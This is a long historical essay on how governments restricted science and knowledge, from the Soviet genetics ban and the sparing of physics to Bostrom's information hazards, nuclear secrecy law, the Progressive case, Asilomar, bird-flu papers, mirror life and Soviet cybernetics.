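The Soviet ban on genetics went much further. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, denied that genes exist, and promised to improve harvests quickly. Geneticists who opposed him were already in danger in the 1930s. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

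In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the Communist Party official responsible for science, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side and personally edited the speech Lysenko was preparing for the agricultural academy. On the last day of the academy's meeting that August, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, after which nobody could safely disagree. Over the next few weeks officials dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and destroyed stocks of fruit flies used in breeding experiments. The ban on genetics covered teaching and research throughout the country.

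Lysenko presented genetics as contrary to Marxism, arguing that its unchanging genes left no room for remaking nature. But Stalin's corrections to Lysenko's text, which the historian Kirill Rossianov found in the archives, suggest that doctrine was less decisive. Next to Lysenko's claim that every science serves a social class, Stalin wrote: "Ha-ha-ha!!! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" He also removed many references to "bourgeois" science. Stalin had believed since his youth that living things inherit acquired characteristics, and the country had just been through the famine of 1946–47. He probably chose Lysenko's biology because he thought it would feed people sooner, with the added advantage that it sounded Marxist.

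The ban continued after Stalin died in 1953. In 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko, but the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also liked Lysenko's promises about farming. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and within months his successors removed Lysenko as director of his institute and let schools and universities teach genetics again, about sixteen years after the ban began.

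### Why physics escaped

Physics was to be next. Late in 1948 the Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy of Sciences began organising a national conference to condemn "idealism" in physics, a Marxist term for treating reality as dependent on the mind. The accusers, many of them from Moscow University, saw idealism in relativity and quantum mechanics. The organising committee met 42 times and drafted a resolution denouncing several leading physicists. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949, but the authorities cancelled it days before.

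David Holloway gives the usual explanation in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the atomic project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the two theories were really idealist. Kurchatov replied that if the government rejected them, it would have to reject the bomb too. Stalin is then supposed to have told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, because "we can always shoot them later".

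The evidence for this story is weak. It comes from people connected with the atomic project, who told it long afterwards, partly at second hand. Historians have found no order from Stalin that mentions the bomb. Alexei Kojevnikov, who studied the committee's records, puts more weight on the quarrel among the physicists. Neither side won, so party officials had no agreed result to approve.

Better evidence comes from 1952, when a book by Soviet philosophers and physicists attacked Einstein's ideas. Eleven physicists, most of them working on nuclear weapons, wrote to Beria asking him to help publish a reply by Vladimir Fock, who argued that both theories were compatible with Marxism. Beria passed their letter to another member of the leadership, and a journal published Fock's reply early in 1953. This shows that bomb physicists could ask Beria for protection and get it, though it doesn't prove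 that the bomb stopped the conference in 1949.

Physics and genetics faced much the same charge within a few months of each other, in the same country and under the same leader. The obvious difference was the military value of physics, but physics also had no Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's with a rival theory that promised practical results. A comparison within genetics avoids the second difference. In 1947 the government had taken the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky out of the prison camps and sent him to a secret laboratory in the Urals to study how radiation affects living things. By later accounts his group continued to do genetics there after the ban of 1948. The group faced the same doctrine and the same favourite as geneticists elsewhere, but the leaders of the atomic project wanted its results.

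The German case supports the same conclusion, although no bomb was at stake. Himmler cleared Heisenberg five months before chemists in Berlin discovered that the uranium atom could be split. Prandtl and Ramsauer both argued that physics was useful, and officials listened. A science seems to be safest when its practitioners can convince the ruler that he will soon need them. Physicists could do this more easily than geneticists, who needed years of breeding to produce better crops, or specialists in cybernetics (the study of control and communication), whom the Soviet press attacked a few years later.

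### A model of state, church and science

In *Forbidden Fruits*, the economists Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni (2022) model a government that weighs a discovery's usefulness against its threat to belief. This government acts for religious people who value their faith, unlike the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who fear being replaced. Bénabou and colleagues note that their model can be extended to other ideologies with political power, including communism and Nazism.

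In each generation, the state first decides whether to pay for censors, before knowing what scientists will find. Scientists may then make a discovery, which makes everyone richer if it spreads but may also weaken belief. Censors block the discoveries that would weaken belief, so the country forgoes the income from them. If there are no censors, the church chooses whether to reinterpret its teaching, which takes effort but restores belief to its old strength. Finally, the state taxes people and spends the money on either religion or secular services such as roads.

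The strength of belief, *b*, is what one coin of public spending on religion is worth to a believer, measured in coins of his own. If the church isn't going to adapt, the state pays for censors when

t ≤ p · [V(b) − (1 + g) · V(b′)]

where t is the tax rate needed to pay the censors, p is the chance that a belief-weakening discovery arrives, g is the income it would bring, b′ is the strength of belief afterwards, and V is how well off believers are at a given strength of belief.

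Suppose that b is 10, and that the explosive would reduce it to 8 while raising incomes by 10 per cent. Suppose also that a tax rate of t raises t − t² of people's income, because higher taxes lead them to hide more or work less. V(b) is then (b + 1)²/4b. Believers get 3.03 without the explosive and 1.1 × 2.53 = 2.78 with it. If the chance of such a discovery is one half, the queen will tax people up to about 12 per cent to pay for censors. But if the explosive would raise incomes by 20 per cent, believers would get 3.04 with it, and she wouldn't censor it even if censorship were free. The atomic bomb protected Soviet physics in a similar way, by making the gain from it too large to give up.

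Whether the priests adapt depends on the strength of belief, b. Suppose reinterpreting the thunder costs them 0.055 for each unit of belief. At b = 10, reinterpretation would cost 0.55 and save religious benefits worth only 0.51, because a very devout country will keep paying for temples anyway. The priests therefore leave their teaching alone, and the queen needs censors. At b = 3, reinterpretation costs 0.165 and saves 0.171, so the priests do it, and the queen can allow the explosive without harming the faith. Where belief is very weak, people would rather have roads than temples, and neither the state nor the church tries to protect the faith.

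Ideas also become harder to contain as a country learns more, so a fairly devout country eventually stops censoring, but an extremely devout one may never stop. Bénabou and colleagues illustrate the consequences with rough numbers. They assume a 24 per cent chance each year of an innovation that raises productivity by 10 per cent, with a quarter of innovations weakening belief. Under these assumptions, a country that blocks the belief-weakening innovations would fall behind by 16 per cent in a generation, and would have about an 80 per cent chance of still blocking them 25 years later.

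The model's idea of repair helps explain several historical cases. Fock repaired Soviet doctrine when he argued that quantum mechanics was good Marxism, and Himmler did something similar when he told Heisenberg to separate the physics from the physicist. But the model does not easily explain why the Church banned the repair that Foscarini offered in 1615, because it treats the Church as one actor that adapts whenever adapting is worth the effort. Accepting Foscarini's booklet would have taken little effort, but it would have meant letting a friar settle what Scripture meant. The model also leaves out someone like Lysenko, who offers the state a more agreeable science and promises that it will bring greater economic returns.

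Bénabou and colleagues offer evidence that is suggestive at best. Across countries and across US states, they find fewer patents per person where people are more religious, even after controlling for income, population and education. They don't claim that religion causes the difference, and the relationship is not significant in countries that have been communist. Their historical evidence is weaker. They list a 1515 Ottoman ban on printing, on pain of death, and use the blocked press to help explain why Europe overtook the Muslim world, but Schwartz's search for the decree showed that the ban probably never existed.

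### What censorship cost

Bénabou and colleagues assume that censors stop every discovery they target. Becker and colleagues tested how effective real censors were, using the lists of forbidden authors that Catholic authorities issued in the sixteenth century and a catalogue of some 710,000 editions from across Europe. Universities, cities and local inquisitions published their own lists, beginning with the University of Paris in 1544. For each list, Becker and colleagues measured how often printers published the listed authors before and after it appeared, and compared the change with that for unlisted authors. This controls for anything that affected all authors alike, such as a slump in the book trade.

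Before the Paris list, the chance that printers in a given city would publish a given listed author in a given decade was 2.3 per cent. Afterwards it fell by 1.5 percentage points more than for other authors, or about two thirds of the earlier rate. The effect was 2.1 points in France and 1.3 in nearby places outside French control. The Roman list of 1559 had weaker effects. The Spanish list changed almost nothing, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had already been frightening printers for a long time.

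The size of the Paris effect is uncertain. In a 2023 draft of the same study, Becker and colleagues report the same 1.5-point fall but call it a 23 per cent decrease, which implies that the chance started at about 6.5 per cent. The draft's introduction still has the two-thirds figure. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since listed and unlisted authors did about equally well in the decades before most of the lists.

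A fall in printing doesn't show how much knowledge people lost, because readers could keep old copies or smuggle in new ones, and most of the forbidden books were about religion. The 2021 version also linked censorship to slower growth of cities. The abstract of the 2023 draft omits that claim and reports that censorship made cities less attractive to famous people. The CAGE Research Centre (2022) summarises the finding as creative people moving to places that resisted censorship. But a tolerant, prosperous city might well attract both forbidden books and talented people, even if the books did not draw the people there.

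Blasutto and de la Croix collected the names of nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted every edition of their work in modern library catalogues, and noted whom the Church had censored. The typical Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 93 publications, counting later editions, against 27 for the typical scholar of 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland the figure rose from 77 to 137 over the same period. The Church also tended to censor the most successful authors. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the typical censored author had nearly 1,200 publications.

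Comparing Italy with Britain can't separate the effect of censorship from that of Italy's other troubles, so Blasutto and de la Croix built a model of how scholars learn. Each generation reads the previous generation's books and builds on the best of them. Printers choose between books that comply with Church teaching and "revolutionary" ones, depending on which are better. Censorship keeps some revolutionary books from the next generation, which then writes worse revolutionary books, so printers turn to compliant ones. They estimated the model's six unknown quantities by matching it to the Italian figures.

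In the model's best fit, censors removed 18 per cent of revolutionary books. This cut the share of revolutionary authors from 52 per cent in 1470–1539 to 29 per cent in 1680–1749. Without censorship, it would have risen to 62 per cent. Small losses add up in the model because each generation has fewer revolutionary books to learn from. About half of the effect came from authors moving to safe subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable Roman mathematician born in 1619, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

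Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that average log publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher without censorship, or between 27 and 59 per cent higher under other assumptions. The averages are 6.0 without censorship and 4.2 with it. Because the scale is logarithmic, that gap represents roughly a sixfold difference in publications, not a 43 per cent difference. The fall in Italian incomes lowered the log average by about a quarter as much as censorship did.

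These numbers depend on the model being right, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. Blasutto and de la Croix tested the model on Britain, with censorship set to zero and a lower starting level of knowledge, and it matched the British figures fairly well. But the test has only a few data points, and British and Italian scholars differed in much besides censorship. Counting editions also favors famous authors, and Galileo's books still sell partly because of his trial. The Vatican Observatory writer argues that the trial did not drive Italian scientists out of public life, and gives the example of Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit who published a huge survey of astronomy in 1651. Riccioli weighed the arguments for and against a moving earth and decided against it. As a talented man doing compliant work, he fits Blasutto and de la Croix's account quite well.

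Qing China is a test case for how persecution affected educated people in general. Its emperors prosecuted writers for supposed disloyalty in a series of cases called the literary inquisition. The Vatican Observatory writer quotes an account of one case from a 2025 book by Carl Benedikt Frey. Wang Xihou, who was in his sixties, had compiled a dictionary, and provincial officials found nothing wrong with it. But the Qianlong emperor decided that it showed too little respect for the dictionary his grandfather had commissioned. He condemned Wang to death and had 21 of Wang's relatives enslaved, and more than a hundred people were investigated.

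Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, compared places where literary persecutions occurred with similar places where they did not, before and after the persecutions. Afterwards, fewer people in the affected places sat the examinations that led to government posts. Using the 1982 census, they also estimated that the persecutions had lowered literacy by at least two percentage points. They have since replaced this paper, so its estimates deserve less weight. The replacement, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2018), found that persecution reduced the number of local charities in an average prefecture by 38 per cent.

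The design is stronger than a comparison of whole countries because it follows Chinese prefectures under the same government over time. Its results would still be misleading if emperors tended to find disloyal writers in places that were already changing for other reasons, such as growing hostility to the dynasty. The emperors were also censoring opinion by punishing disrespect, not forbidding a branch of learning, so the results can't show how much harm banning a science does. They do suggest that people who see a dictionary-maker condemned will avoid many activities besides compiling dictionaries.

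## Fear of the harm the knowledge could do

The atomic bomb probably helped protect Soviet physicists from the party's ideologues. Physicists elsewhere had feared such a bomb since before the war, and some tried to hide the discoveries that made it possible. Like the queen's fear of an explosion in the market square, theirs was a fear of the harm the knowledge could do. Of the four fears, this one is closest to what people now say about advanced AI.

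### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excluded false information, although it also does harm.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by how the information spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. If the queen's enemies learn only that an explosive far stronger than gunpowder exists, their chemists know that the search is worth the money. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already public. A person who wants to do harm has too many options to examine, so a loud warning about the most dangerous ones helps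 him choose.

For the same reason, suppression can backfire. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and people often read a book because a government has banned it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He also sorted hazards by their effects. An *enemy hazard* is the risk that information will strengthen an opponent. A *development hazard* is the risk that progress in some field will give people abilities that cause harm through accidents or widespread misuse, whoever one's opponents are. Bostrom admits that the border between the two is vague, but governments have treated them quite differently.

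Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to dangerous knowledge was to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its costs, and that people could often just invest less in finding something out. He did not conclude that governments should suppress such knowledge, and he warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that for many insiders access to secrets is the main source of their power. So an official who says he fears for the public may also fear for his own position.

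### The physicists' silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of a nuclear bomb years before anyone knew how to make one. From 1933 he looked for an element that would release two neutrons when one neutron hit it, so that each could release two more. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how leading British physicists brushed him off. They thought his reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

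In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had found that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Their group finished writing up the results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed for silence. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the papers.

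Szilard's circle proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but that editors wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The American editor cooperated, and two prominent British physicists promised support. The plan now depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Joliot cabled back that he wanted to keep publishing.

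His colleagues later remembered several reasons. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His group needed to be first in order to win money for nuclear power, which seemed much nearer than a bomb. He had also read an American press release that wrongly suggested others had already announced the crucial result. Weart thinks the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them.

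On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries, as Szilard had predicted.

After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing.

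The scientists took his advice. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the figure, but withheld it when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that could also split. Around the start of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, and he became head of a committee that would review fission papers before publication. In mid-June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process without seeing the connection. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication, which helped Breit's plan win acceptance, and within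 weeks his committee controlled what American physicists could publish on fission. The *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, after an exchange of letters that APS News (2024) describes.

German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption in 1940, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may overstate its importance, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities in the graphite explained the bad result, but the army judged pure graphite too expensive.

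The silence also attracted attention in the Soviet Union. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. This is a clear example of what Bostrom warns about concealment, but Flerov probably wasn't decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported the British and American projects shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. The Wilson Center, a research institute that publishes Soviet documents, says that scientists and intelligence reports together prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

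### Born secret

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and gave each worker only the information his own job required. Some of the scientists did not expect secrecy to last. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck were prominent among those who tried to tell policymakers that many countries would be able to make atomic bombs if they had the material, and they favoured international control.

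Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. But lawmakers found the two hard to separate, and early that year they learned of Soviet spying in North America. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, concludes that Congress imposed controls on nuclear information that went beyond any it adopted before or afterwards.

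The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and its use for power. Ordinarily an official has to decide that a piece of information is secret. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, and officials can only release it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born classified" or "born secret". Quist points out the odd result that a private person could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a security clearance. The law forbids only telling anyone about the discovery without authorisation, not thinking of it.

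The other provisions reserved the field for the state. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The act revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and compensated the patent owners. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

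In March 1950 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges when the commission asked them to.

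Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for long. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the project, and Britain followed in 1952. A good deal of information about fission was also public. Early in 1946, a group of authors submitted a book on the subject to the publisher McGraw-Hill. They insisted that a physicist of any nationality could learn everything in it from recent journals and the US government's own published report on the bomb. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes how the book still got them into trouble.

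Congress loosened the rules in 1954 because American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Quist notes that this meant accepting the risk that countries receiving reactors would use them to make weapons. Like the rulers in the economists' models, Congress relaxed control where the lost income was large. It kept the doctrine, and federal regulations (eCFR) still define restricted data as "all data" on weapons design. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy used a new procedure for the first time to classify information that private researchers had produced on separating isotopes with lasers.

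### The *Progressive* case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist and former Air Force pilot, had worked without access to secrets by reading public sources, touring weapons factories and asking questions. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons but did little to stop foreign governments from building them.

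The Department of Energy sued to stop the article. Its lawyers argued that the combined information was restricted data even if each piece was already public. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He wrote that a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

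The case lasted about six months. A researcher for the defense found reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government said that officials had released them by mistake, and the judge kept the injunction in place. But by suing, the government had shown everyone interested in the subject that Morland was roughly right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, set out similar information in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn.

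Because the case ended this way, no higher court ruled on whether the born secret doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. Quist knows of no other lawsuit in which the government tried to enforce the doctrine against a private party that refused to comply. Nobody has shown that any country built a bomb with Morland's help, which counts in his favour, but a government that had done so would be unlikely to admit it.

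### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies a weaker version of this control to every field. When the head of a defence or other interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, as the Patent Office explained in the Federal Register (2025). The order can cover an invention that a private person made without government money. Orders range from export restrictions to a ban on all disclosure.

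The Federation of American Scientists publishes the Patent Office's figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government imposed 45 new orders in the 2020 fiscal year and 356 in 2024, when it lifted only 40. The Navy and the Air Force asked for about four fifths of the new orders in 2024.

The system suppresses outsiders' work less than these figures suggest. Only 76 of the 674 new orders in those five years fell on private inventors, and none of those came in 2024. Most of the rest probably cover work that the military paid for. Secrecy orders seldom destroy an invention, since the armed forces can usually go on using it, but they can be hard on an owner who has no other customer. FAS's *Invention Secrecy* records that two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for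 $63,000 in 2015. In Britain, which has a similar law, an inventor can't escape a secrecy direction even by withdrawing the application, according to Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish*.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the secrecy works. The economist Daniel Gross studied the roughly 11,000 secrecy orders that the US government issued during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also led to fewer later inventions that built on it.

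### Asilomar

In biology, too, scientists became alarmed before governments did. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

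In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including some of the technique's inventors, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined bacterial DNA to genes from tumour viruses. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments off limits.

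The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976. This was licensing, one of the six acts. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further that summer and asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments. It allowed them under local rules early the next year, after a citizens' panel studied the question. As experiments went on without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by bacteria carrying a human gene.

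The pause was short, and the people who asked for it would have done the experiments themselves. They were a small group who mostly knew each other. But Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used the new genetics to develop biological weapons, although the country had signed a treaty in 1972 banning them. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

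### Bird flu papers and gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic, and the NIH had paid for much of the work. At the time, health authorities knew of nearly 600 people who had caught H5N1, usually from poultry, and about 60 per cent of them had died.

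In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the methods and the details of the mutations. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to release the idea and hold back the data. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments the next month. The plan failed because nobody had a legal way to share the missing details with the scientists and health officials who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the American board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, and granted it. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

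Accidents in government laboratories then frightened the White House. In 2014 officials discovered that workers had mishandled live anthrax and bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped funding some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. The freeze covered experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people, and the government asked privately funded researchers to pause such work too. In December 2017 it replaced the freeze with a review of each risky proposal. The reviewers soon approved further work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

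The dispute over whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a Chinese laboratory revived the issue. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline in September 2025. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of studies, and researchers complained that they couldn't tell which experiments the order covered. The order also called for a strategy to limit research that the government doesn't fund, but an American president can withdraw grants much more easily than he can forbid a private laboratory to study a virus.

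Ending support does little to hide what scientists already know. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu were already public.

### Mirror life

The most recent alarm concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for the same kind of molecule. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

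In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists called in *Science* for researchers not to create a mirror cell, a living cell built from mirror images of natural molecules. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that natural predators such as viruses couldn't attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought that building one would take at least a decade. Adamala herself had worked towards a mirror cell before the risks changed her mind. The group asked funders not to support work towards creating one, but did not want to restrict research on mirror molecules or other work that stops well short of a living cell.

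Adamala's group warned early, as Szilard first did in 1935, but Szilard was nearly alone. By the time other physicists joined him in 1939, laboratories in New York and Paris were already getting the same result. Adamala's group spoke together before anyone had made the product or invested heavily in it. It also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the danger, accepting an attention hazard in the hope of persuading other scientists. That seems sensible when a lone malicious person could not do the work and the people likely to do it are reading the report. It may look worse if the work becomes much easier.

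### Do leaders monopolise knowledge they fear as a weapon?

The atomic bomb suggests that leaders who fear some knowledge as a weapon will reserve it for themselves. The cases in biology look different.

| Case | Who was afraid | What followed | Did the knowledge spread? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Physicists, many of them refugees | Scientists' own censorship | Yes in 1939; less in 1940 | Built a bomb from 1942 |
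| Nuclear data, from 1946 | Congress and the military | Reserving knowledge to the state; licensing | Yes, within a few years | Kept it and built more bombs |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Department of Energy | Reserving knowledge to the state | Yes, within months | Kept its weapons |
| Secret patents, from 1951 | Mostly the military | Reserving knowledge to the state | Largely unknown | Could use the inventions |
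| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The researchers | A voluntary pause, then licensing | Yes, openly | Left it to laboratories in the US; made weapons in the USSR |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Biosecurity advisers | A voluntary pause; a Dutch export licence | Yes, in full | Neither gave it up nor kept it |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 and from 2025 | The White House | Ending support | Earlier results stayed public | Stopped paying for some of it |
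| Mirror life, from 2024 | Researchers in the field | A call not to build it | The chemistry is public | Had no such organism to keep |

Bostrom's distinction between enemy and development hazards explains most of the pattern. When American leaders feared that an enemy would use the knowledge, they kept it secret and went on using it themselves. The Soviet government did much the same. *S.I. Vavilov's manuscript letter to Stalin* (Krivonosov, 2000) describes a letter in which Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, suggested to Stalin how to tell which physics should be secret. When leaders mainly feared accidents, or misuse by anyone, they chose licences and funding rules.

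Physical differences also matter, because a government can own nearly all the enriched uranium in a country but not every bacterium. A disease can also infect the army that releases it, which is one reason the United States found it fairly easy to give up its biological weapons in 1969. Biopreparat shows that this risk doesn't deter every government. It also shows that any count of state monopolies on dangerous science is probably too low, because successful ones leave little for historians to find.

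Bostrom argues that monopolising a weapon can be a mistake even for the strongest country. If secrets about each new generation of weapons always leak before long, a country that is already far ahead gains little by inventing the next generation, and its rivals soon have it too. It would do better to advance as slowly as it safely can.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer made a similar argument, advising the American government not to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Most of its members argued that atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack and that the United States could set an example of restraint. President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and after they said yes, he decided in January 1950 to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952,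 and the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

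## Governments that restricted computers and computer science

In the winter of 1945–46, Los Alamos scientists used ENIAC, the US Army's new electronic computer, for a trial calculation on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet weapons designers soon wanted computers of their own, and they got them in the same years that Soviet writers were attacking the science that had grown up around the machines.

### Cybernetics and the secret computers

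The American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that animals and machines regulate themselves in much the same way, by measuring the results of their actions and adjusting. His followers compared the brain to a digital computer. In January 1950 *Time* magazine put an American computer on its cover with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Soviet journalists were short of material for their quota of anti-American propaganda. That May the science editor of the *Literary Gazette* wrote a scornful article about the *Time* cover.

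Soviet philosophers and psychologists also attacked cybernetics. They called it "reactionary" because it supposedly aimed to replace class-conscious workers with obedient machines, and "idealistic" because it treated information as real although it isn't material. In *Russian Scandals*, Slava Gerovitch (2001) compares Soviet critics' readings of American cybernetics to a parlour game in which players whisper a message round a circle and see how it changes.

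The critics never objected to computers themselves. In January 1950, four months before the first article, the government had secretly ordered two large computers, and at Stalin's request the decree named the people responsible for each. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) shows how Soviet computer designers protected themselves by treating the computer as a giant calculator with no philosophical meaning. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". The Russian editor of Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, renamed it *The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission*. Wiener's book came out in Russian ten years after the original.

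Doctrine therefore kept Soviet scientists from using computers for certain purposes, mainly in biology and the social sciences. Secrecy and military use of the machines restricted them more. In 1955 a commission recommended that the Academy of Sciences' computing centre give at least 20 per cent of its machine time to unclassified work, but its members were leading defence researchers and hardly followed the advice. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked at the centre in the mid-1950s, remembered bomb designers using the computer by day and rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes left for the astronomers.

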